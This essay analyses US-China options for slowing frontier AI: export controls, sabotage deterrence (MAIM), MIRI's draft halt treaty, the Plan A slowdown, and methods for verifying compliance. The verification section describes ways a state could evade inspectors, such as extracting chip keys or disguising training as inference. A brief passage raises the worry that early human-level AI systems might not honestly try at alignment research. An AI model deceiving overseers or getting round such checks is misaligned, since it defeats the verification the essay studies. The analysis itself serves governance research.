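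American politics also weakens enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department reportedly paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. It did not restrict trade with Megaspeed and six other firms until 23 November, after details of the case had leaked and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. If a chip company can delay a penalty for months, Beijing may reasonably assign a low value to *q*.

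BIS said the November rule would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, and did not mention any AI agreement that might lead the United States to relax them. To turn the rule into the kind of bargain Goldstein and Salib want, Washington would have to say what China could do to have it lifted.

### China's hold on critical minerals

China can also restrict trade. In October 2025 it announced worldwide export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. The United States had recently extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its trade blacklists. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each side suspended its measure for a year. China also agreed to license exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension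 of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The American suspension was set to end on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

This episode is the best recent evidence on how throttling works between the two countries. Pressure produced a deal within weeks, which supports Goldstein and Salib's basic idea. But the deal only removed the pressure each side had put on the other, and both the United States and China gave up a restriction. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of disrupted trade was by then reshaping American chip policy. An American threat to restrict chips until China accepts pacing would invite the same response from China, and Washington would have to tolerate shortages for longer than it did in 2025.

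### How far controls widen the gap

The American lead over China looks larger in hardware than in models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that the United States is a few months ahead in AI research and development but has about nine times as much computing power for AI. He concludes that it can slow research and keep its lead while continuing to deploy AI, because its real advantage is in computing power, where he puts the lead at several years. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, also thinks that people who expect a slowdown to give China victory misjudge China's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles.

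A rough formula converts a lead in computing power into time. If one country has *k* times as much as another, and the second country's computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, the second will reach the first country's present level in

log k / log g

years. A tenfold lead is worth one year if *g* is 10 and two years if *g* is about 3.2. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the same range, about one to two years. The lead in models is shorter, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models and have rented American chips.

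Rhodium Group compared two American policies. The transactional policy would let Chinese firms rent computing power from large American cloud companies. The strict policy would stop chip smuggling, enforce the limits on remote access and withdraw the H200 licences. It would double the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12 times. That would add roughly four to seven months to the American lead, using the values of *g* above. The estimates for 2030 depend heavily on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

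| US computing power in 2030, as a multiple of China's | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 | 3 |
| Strict policy | 17 | 5 |

If American policy does not affect Chinese chip production, strict controls widen the gap whether that production grows quickly or slowly. But if strict controls drive China to expand quickly, while easy access to American chips would keep its own industry small, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. The United States would have gained only a temporary lead from strict controls.

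*The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) argues that tighter controls strengthen China's system of incentives for acquiring AI capabilities, because they deepen the dependence that motivates it. However, the Carnegie Endowment points out that China's drive for a domestic supply chain long predates the American restrictions, and that the Chinese government had signalled that customers would have to keep using Huawei chips. Chinese policy may therefore matter more than American export policy. David Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that Chinese chips were falling further behind, in significant part because of the controls. If he is right, China's incentives had not yet produced competitive chips.

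### To the table or away from it

Even if the controls slow China down, they may not make it more willing to negotiate. Officials in Beijing could agree to pacing to avoid tighter controls. They could also conclude that Washington wants to hold China back in any case and that safety talks are another way to do it.

Some Chinese commentary fits the second reading. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The Cold War is not a reassuring precedent in Beijing either. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart there how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build towards nuclear coordination,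 and the counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

This evidence comes from one account and one conversation. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026), a broader survey of Chinese opinion, found official pushback against calls for a slowdown. Technology and policy experts were sceptical but did not reject the idea, much like their counterparts in the United States. Sceptics may still be open to an offer, but a threat that confirmed their suspicions could turn them against an agreement.

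Thorbecke argues that AI safety talks need insulation from the economic contest and that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips", which is close to the opposite of what Goldstein and Salib recommend. Her approach suits an incident channel, but it doesn't explain why China would accept a limit it currently prefers to refuse. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not obviously racing towards superintelligence, it may need less persuading than the throttling proposal assumes, and a generous offer could be safer than a threat.

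The history of the controls makes an American promise hard to believe. The United States imposed them to protect its military and technological lead, and has loosened and tightened them for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China has seen it restrict trade when no pacing deal was on offer, which raises *r* in the formula, and back down under pressure, which lowers *q*. A written schedule could help with both. For example, the United States could commit to lifting the limits on remote access once China admitted inspectors to its largest data centres, and to restoring them if China expelled the inspectors.

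Even a successful agreement would become less secure over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing even if both sides obey a pause, so a country that secretly resumed work could match the most advanced AI from before the pause sooner. A hidden project that would have needed 24 months at the start of the pause would need about six once its available computing power had quadrupled. Keeping chip controls in place would slow that growth in China, but easing them is the main thing Washington has to offer.

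### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Trade pressure mostly suits the country that is ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes another form of pressure, the threat of sabotage, which the country behind can use as well. It argues that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could use its lead to endanger that superpower's survival. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other.

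States would spy on one another's AI projects and respond in escalating steps, which might start with cyberattacks and disruption of the chip supply and go as far as missile strikes on data centres and power plants. In a more stable version, they would announce these steps in advance and keep their AI facilities open to disruption. They might also install off-switches that both sides control. Neither country could then race ahead, and AI could advance at a similar, regulated pace in both.

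Critics have read this as a call to attack foreign data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that they are describing a situation that may soon exist, just as analysts of mutual assured destruction were not advocating nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers a regime of threatened sabotage a possible default outcome, and notes that the threat alone might lead states to police themselves. Such a regime can begin without any state signing or ratifying an agreement, which gives MAIM an advantage in political feasibility over any treaty.

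Threats of this kind could also lead to a treaty. In the scenario from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an American company builds a system that can do almost any remote job, at a time when the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears an intelligence explosion and threatens war unless American development slows. The United States agrees to a mostly one-sided deal under which it is the main country monitored. China secures this deal despite having fewer chips because it can credibly threaten something worse than lost trade.

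### Can sabotage deter self-improvement?

MAIM requires a state to notice a rival's bid for dominance while it can still stop it. Recursive self-improvement makes this difficult because it is a matter of degree and can happen entirely inside a company. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. Even with confidential data, METR could not determine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. If each generation of AI took ten days to build, as in the fast case considered for the waiting period, a company could build nine more generations in the three months a rival state might need to confirm its suspicions.

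A state could act on weaker evidence, but then it would often be wrong. Suppose that one suspicious project in 20 is a real bid for dominance. Suppose also that intelligence services raise the alarm over 90% of the real bids and 20% of the others. The probability that an alarm is correct is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 19%

About four attacks in five would hit an ordinary project. Companies would also learn that ordinary research could provoke an attack, so they would have less reason to avoid dangerous research.

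The threat must also be credible. States have sabotaged foreign weapons programmes before. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China both do. A leader would risk war with a nuclear power only if they believed the rival's AI was about to give it a decisive lead. Rhodium Group describes an unresolved dispute between people who expect full RSI to give the frontrunner such a lead and people who expect its effects to be gradual. A government that expects gradual effects would be unlikely to carry out the threat.

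Covert cyberattacks are less risky and so easier to threaten credibly. But if a state hides its responsibility for an attack, the victim may not recognize it as a warning and may blame a technical fault or another country. A government could also mistake a break-in by runaway AI agents for sabotage by another state and retaliate.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies another problem with escalation. AI could improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible, and large state-backed projects might become very resistant to cyberattacks. Deterrence would then depend on threats to fire missiles, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Leaders would have to choose between a grave act of war and doing nothing.

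*Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers this by proposing to keep facilities vulnerable on purpose. The proposal partly conflicts with the advice that developers should protect their models against theft by foreign states, but a company could guard its model weights closely while its data centre still depended on an exposed power line. It is harder to see why a government that expected to win would leave the power line exposed. Sabotage also does not erase what researchers have learned, so an attack might delay the victim only until it rebuilt somewhere better hidden.

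### Giving every country an off-switch

A multi-country version of MAIM would replace the standoff between two powers with an international body. This body would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI into a few monitored sites and develop AI there, as in the MAGIC proposal. Unlike in MAGIC, member states could also stop the work themselves. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could vote to switch off the chips remotely. As a last resort, a single state could bomb the sites, which would be located far from cities to limit deaths.

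The arrangement would ease several of MAIM's problems. Inspectors would already be at the sites, so states would depend less on espionage to detect a trigger for action. States could also turn off some chips instead of choosing between a cyberattack and a missile. The body could punish a violator first by cutting off its access to the best models, and then to computing power. With ten members and a 30% threshold, any three could halt a project, and no great power could veto a halt to its own.

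A low threshold for shutting off chips could let three members stop useful work to extract money or help their own companies, and the body would need a rule for turning the chips back on. The off-switch would not work on hidden chips, and better algorithms would let a state do more with them each year. Countries with equal access to AI could still race to use it in their armies and factories.

The larger obstacle is getting the leading powers to join. France, Britain and the European Union could start such a body with other willing countries and announce in advance which projects they would act against, but they would have little frontier computing power to put into it. The United States would have to place most of its AI chips under switches that a minority of foreign governments could use, and the Trump administration already opposes global rules on AI. China would have to accept the same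 switches while it was still behind. Pressuring both governments to change their minds would probably require the threat of attack, with the same risks of error and escalation as in the two-power version.

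## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

A treaty would have to specify what AI each country may build, whereas countries can threaten each other's AI projects without agreeing on this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, draft a fifteen-article agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt the growth of general AI capabilities worldwide until people knew how to develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades. They do not expect governments to adopt it soon, and offer it as an end goal.

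Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, and Akash Wasil drafted an earlier treaty in November 2023. Its main provision was a global compute cap, a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. It left the parties to negotiate an agency to enforce the cap. MIRI's draft also includes a cap and adds rules on chips, research and the use of force.

### Limits on training

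Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence or to permit work that brings it materially closer. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so members would presume that anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would then need to establish the size of a training run but not its purpose.

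| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, and approval by both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban's threshold is below the training compute of frontier models in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 cites an estimate that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the compute threshold low because they do not know where the danger begins. The separate limit on existing models covers those whose weights are already public.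 Governments cannot recall these models, but they can forbid large improvements to them.

A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show officials its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and approve in writing, so an American company training a mid-sized model would need a Chinese official's signature. A companion version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is milder. It would let a developer go ahead if the international agency neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days.

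### Finding and registering the chips

The training limits can't be enforced unless members know where the chips are. Article V covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Well-funded university laboratories have clusters of about that size. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in declared facilities open to inspection. Members would have 120 days to find and register every covered cluster. They would also have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Chip factories could operate only under monitoring.

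The figure of 16 chips follows from the training limits. At good efficiency an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them need

10^22 / (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^5 seconds

or about a week, to reach the level at which monitoring begins. They would need two years to reach the banned level. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would get there in under three hours, so one large undeclared site could break the treaty in an afternoon.

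The 120-day deadline looks optimistic even by the draft's own timetable. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They expect the rest to take about two years. This delay matters less than it seems because a small number of large facilities hold most of the world's AI chips.

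### Why the limits cover research

Article VIII restricts research as well as training because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that needs *C* FLOP today would therefore need C / 3^t after *t* years. If a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP today, developers could build it within the 10^24 limit after

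log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

After another 4.2 years they could build it with 10^22 FLOP, without telling anyone. So a cap on training alone would delay this model by about four years. Lowering the limits at the same pace would eventually require monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump could come with little warning, and an approach other than today's deep learning might need far fewer chips. However, the threefold estimate comes from years in which researchers published freely and had growing computing power for experiments, so a cap on training would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat even if research stayed legal.

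The article restricts four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise its capabilities or cut the computation it needs
- ways of training outside monitored facilities or around the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would class each line of restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue under monitoring. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and would have to stop anyone in their territory from doing it.

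Many scientists would call this censorship, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a publication from explaining how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. The act is also weak evidence that secrecy works, since the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb three years after Congress passed it.

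The best reply to the charge of censorship is that a research ban may be less intrusive than the alternative. Without a ban, the state must monitor more and more computers if algorithms keep improving, whereas a ban would restrict fairly few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work, and they expect most researchers to obey the law. But these small numbers are less reassuring than they were in 2025, because a few people with capable AI agents may now be able to do work that used to take a large team.

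### What would happen to automated AI R&D

The first paragraph of Article VIII would stop automated AI R&D by restricting research into better training methods, whether people or AI systems do the research. RSI also requires using those methods to train new models, and the limits in Article IV would prohibit a laboratory that found a better method from using it to train a large successor.

The treaty would still allow people to keep using existing models, including commercial chatbots, and to look for better ways to prompt them. They could also train small models and research particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and industrial automation.

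This division between forbidden training and permitted use was easier to defend when MIRI published it. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, an agreement would also have to control how people used it, which would require more invasive checks. A year later, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI development work.

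A treaty signed now would leave such models in service. Inspectors would have to tell whether a model was designing a training algorithm or writing ordinary software on the same chips. Article VII requires operators to switch chips off if officials cannot be confident that nobody is using them for prohibited work. Applied strictly, this rule would close many of the data centres that the draft is meant to keep open.

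That would add to the agreement's already large drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead and hurt industry and financial markets. They reply that the world would keep the AI it has, along with most specialised research. This may satisfy people who use chatbots at work, but it will not satisfy investors in the companies building data centres in the expectation of much better models, and those companies have more influence in Washington than chatbot users do.

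### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would decide by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that runs inspections and sets the detailed limits. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a limit for up to 30 days without the council's approval. The council could also amend the treaty on its own, so the United States and China could change the rules for every other country that joined.

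In return, other countries would get access to AI hardware. Only members could own large AI clusters, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to anyone else. Taiwan, which makes most of these chips, is a special case because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement without joining, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

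The companion version has a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, which decides most matters by majority. The difference is clearest in challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected secret sites. A majority of the 15 could send inspectors to a site in Nevada or Sichuan over the host's objection. With the two-member council, the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty.

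A refusal would at least alert the other side, and both countries would keep using their own intelligence services. But the draft has no collective penalty that could be imposed on either of the two states most able to build superintelligence. They probably would not consent to a treaty that had one. In 1946 the Soviet Union would not give up its veto over punishing atomic violations, and neither power today looks more willing to let a majority of other countries judge it.

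### Outsiders, force and withdrawal

Members would first cut off the supply of chips to countries outside the agreement. If one of those countries still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A single member could take such action on credible evidence, without asking the council first. It would have to explain itself publicly, keep the action proportionate and stop once the threat had ended. It could not annex territory or try to change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

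One objection is that a country that never signed the treaty has not consented to being targeted under it. The draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. The targeted country also would not be bound by the members' promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues answer that states already act this way, citing the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that written rules would make the threat clearer and abuse harder. MIRI adds that a frightened state might attack anyway, and that the agreement gives it other options to try first.

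The argument for written rules has some merit, but attacks on Iran are weak evidence of what would happen if the suspect were Russia or one of the council's own members. The council's review after each action, meant to prevent abuse, is also a weak check on the United States and China, because either could veto a finding that its own strike had been unjustified.

A country could legally leave the agreement, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still use force against it afterwards. The drafters had in mind North Korea, which withdrew from the NPT and later tested a bomb in 2006. These terms might keep a middle-sized country in the agreement, but a great power that had decided to race for superintelligence would have little reason to dismantle its data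 centres first, and nobody could easily force it to. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China each permanently disable the other's clusters.

### How the halt could end

The agreement would last indefinitely, and none of its articles sets a test for lifting the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in their commentary. Alignment researchers might need a years-long record of solving the problems they set themselves, and experts might need to agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also need controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders could add other conditions, for example on unemployment.

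In practice, the limits would loosen when the United States and China agreed to loosen them. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but either country could keep the halt in place for as long as it liked. A government that signed would therefore be giving up a valuable technology for an unknown period, on conditions that nobody yet knows how to measure.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is either. They think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk and still be too short, and that leaders could end a long halt early if the problem proved easy. That is a good argument about risk, but it does not make the treaty easier to sign. The NPT, on which the draft draws heavily, instead began in 1970 with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, once they had seen it work. A fixed first term for an AI halt would give nervous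 governments a way out, but it would also set a known date on which the race could resume.

### What Washington and Beijing would have to believe

Scher and colleagues put the United States and China in charge because no halt would work without both. They estimate that a halt binding only those two countries would last until the next competitor caught up, probably in a couple of years, and that a pause by the United States alone would gain even less time. They expect the two countries together could get almost every other state to join, through benefits or sanctions.

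They also write that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Their case for changing this is that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make leaders act.

The two-state game can show what this argument needs. There, mutual restraint was stable only if the danger *d* was above 0.25, but the game valued a catastrophe at 0, barely worse than losing the race. Suppose instead that a catastrophe is worth −K. A state that breaks away from mutual restraint expects 4(1 − d) − Kd, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. It does better to keep it when

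d > 1 / (4 + K)

If the chance of disaster, *d*, is 0.1, *K* has to be more than 6 for a halt to hold. A state that breaks away gains 1 point if no disaster follows. With *K* that high, a disaster leaves it at least 10 points worse off than if it had broken away safely. Almost anyone who took extinction seriously would rate it as worse than that. So a government that really believed the danger was 10% would keep to a halt as long as its rival did, but would still race if its rival raced.

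The difficulty is convincing governments that the risk is large. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That is a remarkable share for any field, but most respondents gave a lower chance, so a president who wants to keep racing to build superintelligence can find plenty of experts who agree with him.

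The historical precedents in the draft help answer a different question, whether states ever accept limits this strict. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 warheads each. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such precedents show that a measure is possible, not that it will be effective. The signatories also kept powerful fleets and arsenals, so they gave up far less than a government would by forgoing superintelligence if it expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power.

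MIRI responds that a lack of political will is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't". A crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could change this quickly. There has been some movement since the draft appeared. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban the technology, and *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act before "another warning shot". But bills are easy to introduce, and the Trump administration still opposes binding limits.

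Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route. The US and China would first jointly promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips. Next they would open secure channels between officials, tell each other every year about their most consequential systems, and give notice of very large training runs. Only then would they negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify them. The two governments have taken only a small part of this route, and out of order. Their incident channel fits the second step, but they have published no pledge on cyberattacks and no plan to give notice of training runs.

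### Plan A, a slowdown instead of a halt

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a rival plan, called Plan A, as a story about the future. It presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s they let companies train more capable models under a common ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant humans. They then put huge numbers of models at that level to work on alignment inside guarded data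 centres, and go further only once they are very sure of the results.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Size of training runs, and research into better general AI | A shared ceiling on capability, which rises over time |
| AI research | Restricted | Public |
| Automated AI R&D | Prohibited if it would greatly advance general AI | Used under supervision, above all for alignment |
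| Duration | Indefinite, possibly decades | About ten years |
| How it ends | The United States and China agree to lift the limits | Very high confidence in alignment, perhaps around 2040 |

The main reason not to stop completely is that agreements decay. Astral Codex Ten points out that Russia and the United States let their last nuclear arms treaty expire in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Another reason is the missing 1.5% of chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret programme using them would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, so an agreement should achieve its purpose before then.

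Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, puts the chance that an international slowdown or pause would collapse or be badly impaired within five years at roughly 35 to 40%, with wide error bars. If the risk stayed constant, such a deal would have a 36 to 42% chance of surviving ten years intact and a 13 to 18% chance of surviving twenty. A deal might well become more stable over time, as the NPT did, so the twenty-year estimate may be too low. The risk of failure is still a serious problem for a halt that could need to last decades.

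It is less clear which plan would leave the world better off after a collapse. If Plan A collapsed, the world would have several years of alignment research from very capable AI, but the race would restart much closer to superintelligence. If a halt collapsed, the race would restart from further back, with less known about alignment. Plan A is the better choice if those AI systems can do trustworthy safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt that they can. They think early human-level systems may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and researchers may be unable to tell whether the systems are honestly trying.

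The plans also take opposite positions on openness. Plan A would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so that nobody would gain from a secret discovery. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that." By MIRI's reasoning, the same openness would give every hidden project the best available algorithms. Both arguments are sound, and which effect is larger depends on how much a new method can do without a large data centre.

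Plan A has more to offer politically. It promises enormous economic growth during the slowdown, and China would get an enforced tie in a race it is losing. But once governments had signed, Plan A would be harder to keep than a fixed limit on training, because they would have to judge repeatedly whether the next increase in capability was safe, with companies pressing them to say yes.

Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the scenario assumes America has foresight and good judgement, while other countries behave realistically. The scenario therefore does much more to explain why Beijing might accept a deal than why Washington would. Lifland wrote in December that the United States should try to negotiate either Plan A or MIRI's agreement. Both require registering nearly all the world's AI chips and placing foreign inspectors in the data centres that hold them, so a government could start on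 those steps without choosing between the two.

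## Checking compliance with limits on AI research

Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty would both fail if either country could cheat unnoticed. In November 2024, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI surveyed ways to prevent this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assume the cheater is a capable government willing to spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and on deceiving inspectors. Most of the methods they consider nearly ready require a country to let foreigners in, while most of those that would reveal less need years of engineering.

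| Method | What it can detect | What a rival learns | Estimated time to introduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering and locating chips | Chips missing from their declared sites | How many chips a country has, and where | Under 1 year for a registry, 2–4 years for chips that report their location |
| Inspecting data centres | Chips that someone has added, moved or altered | The layout and equipment of the site | Under 1 year for visits, under 2 for watching everything that goes in and out |
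| Monitoring computation | Large training runs | Anything from very little to the code itself | Under 1 year for limits on connections, 1–5 years for re-running work |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Breaches of almost any rule | Whatever the staff disclose | Under 1 year |
| National intelligence | Large hidden sites, suspicious purchases | Whatever its spies can obtain | Under 1 year |

In their estimates, Scher and Thiergart assume that the major powers would act as urgently as the United States did after the September 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. Progress since their estimates seems limited. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that international proposals still depended on tools that were not yet good enough for governments to rely on, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic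 proof that a training run obeyed the rules.

### Finding and counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the production line. Hidden data centres are harder to find, especially if a violator spreads one training run across many of them. A run that needs 100,000 chips could use 20 sites with 5,000 each, and each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.

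Existing chips are the weak point in checking compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has linked only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

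A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places. A reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second cannot have come from more than 150 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. This method reveals only the chip's general location and requires no visit. However, the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could move the chip and leave another device to answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand such an attack.

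Inspectors can count chips with today's technology, and they do not need to check every one. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips at a site but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who looked for 300 chips chosen at random would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. Cameras and guarded gates, which have precedents in nuclear treaties, could then show whether anyone removed more chips.

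These visits should reveal less than inspections of weapons sites did. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that an inspector walking through a data centre would see little beyond the layout, hardware and connections they came to check. It advises governments to keep AI chips away from military equipment so that this remains true.

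### What the chips are computing

Counting chips does not show whether they are training models or running them. Chips that could run models but not train them would help. MIRI noted in March 2026 that the market for chips specialised for inference was growing, but thought a determined state might still manage to train models on them.

The quickest remedy is to restrict the connections between chips. A large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a group of about a hundred can answer customers' questions with only a slow link to the outside. Operators could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors would check the wiring without seeing any code. The limits might prevent some legitimate work with images and video, and they could fail if developers find better ways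 to train models over slow connections.

Sensors could also measure electricity use and network traffic. A cheat might try to disguise training as inference by running it inefficiently. If training normally uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%, slowing training to 20% would make the two look more alike, but training would take twice as long. To make this harder, inspectors could read the code while the chips did permitted work, record the sensor readings, and afterwards look only for departures from them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that these inspectors might have to live on site, with little contact with home, until the secrets they had seen were out of date.

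A fuller method is to account for all the chips' time. The operator logs each training run and saves copies of the model along the way. Inspectors then repeat short stretches of the run in a data centre that both sides trust, and check whether the results match. They would have to confirm nearly all of the work. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. If inspectors could confirm 95% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the remaining 5% would equal the output of 5,000 chips, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about six days.

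Honest operators could also declare less computation than their chips perform. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 FLOP might use 1.5 × 10^25. The undeclared 5 × 10^24 FLOP is five times the draft treaty's limit.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. In their design, equipment in each data centre produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that can later be used to check that data is unchanged, without revealing the data. The operator later takes the data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, test whether the work obeyed the rules, and report only the result.

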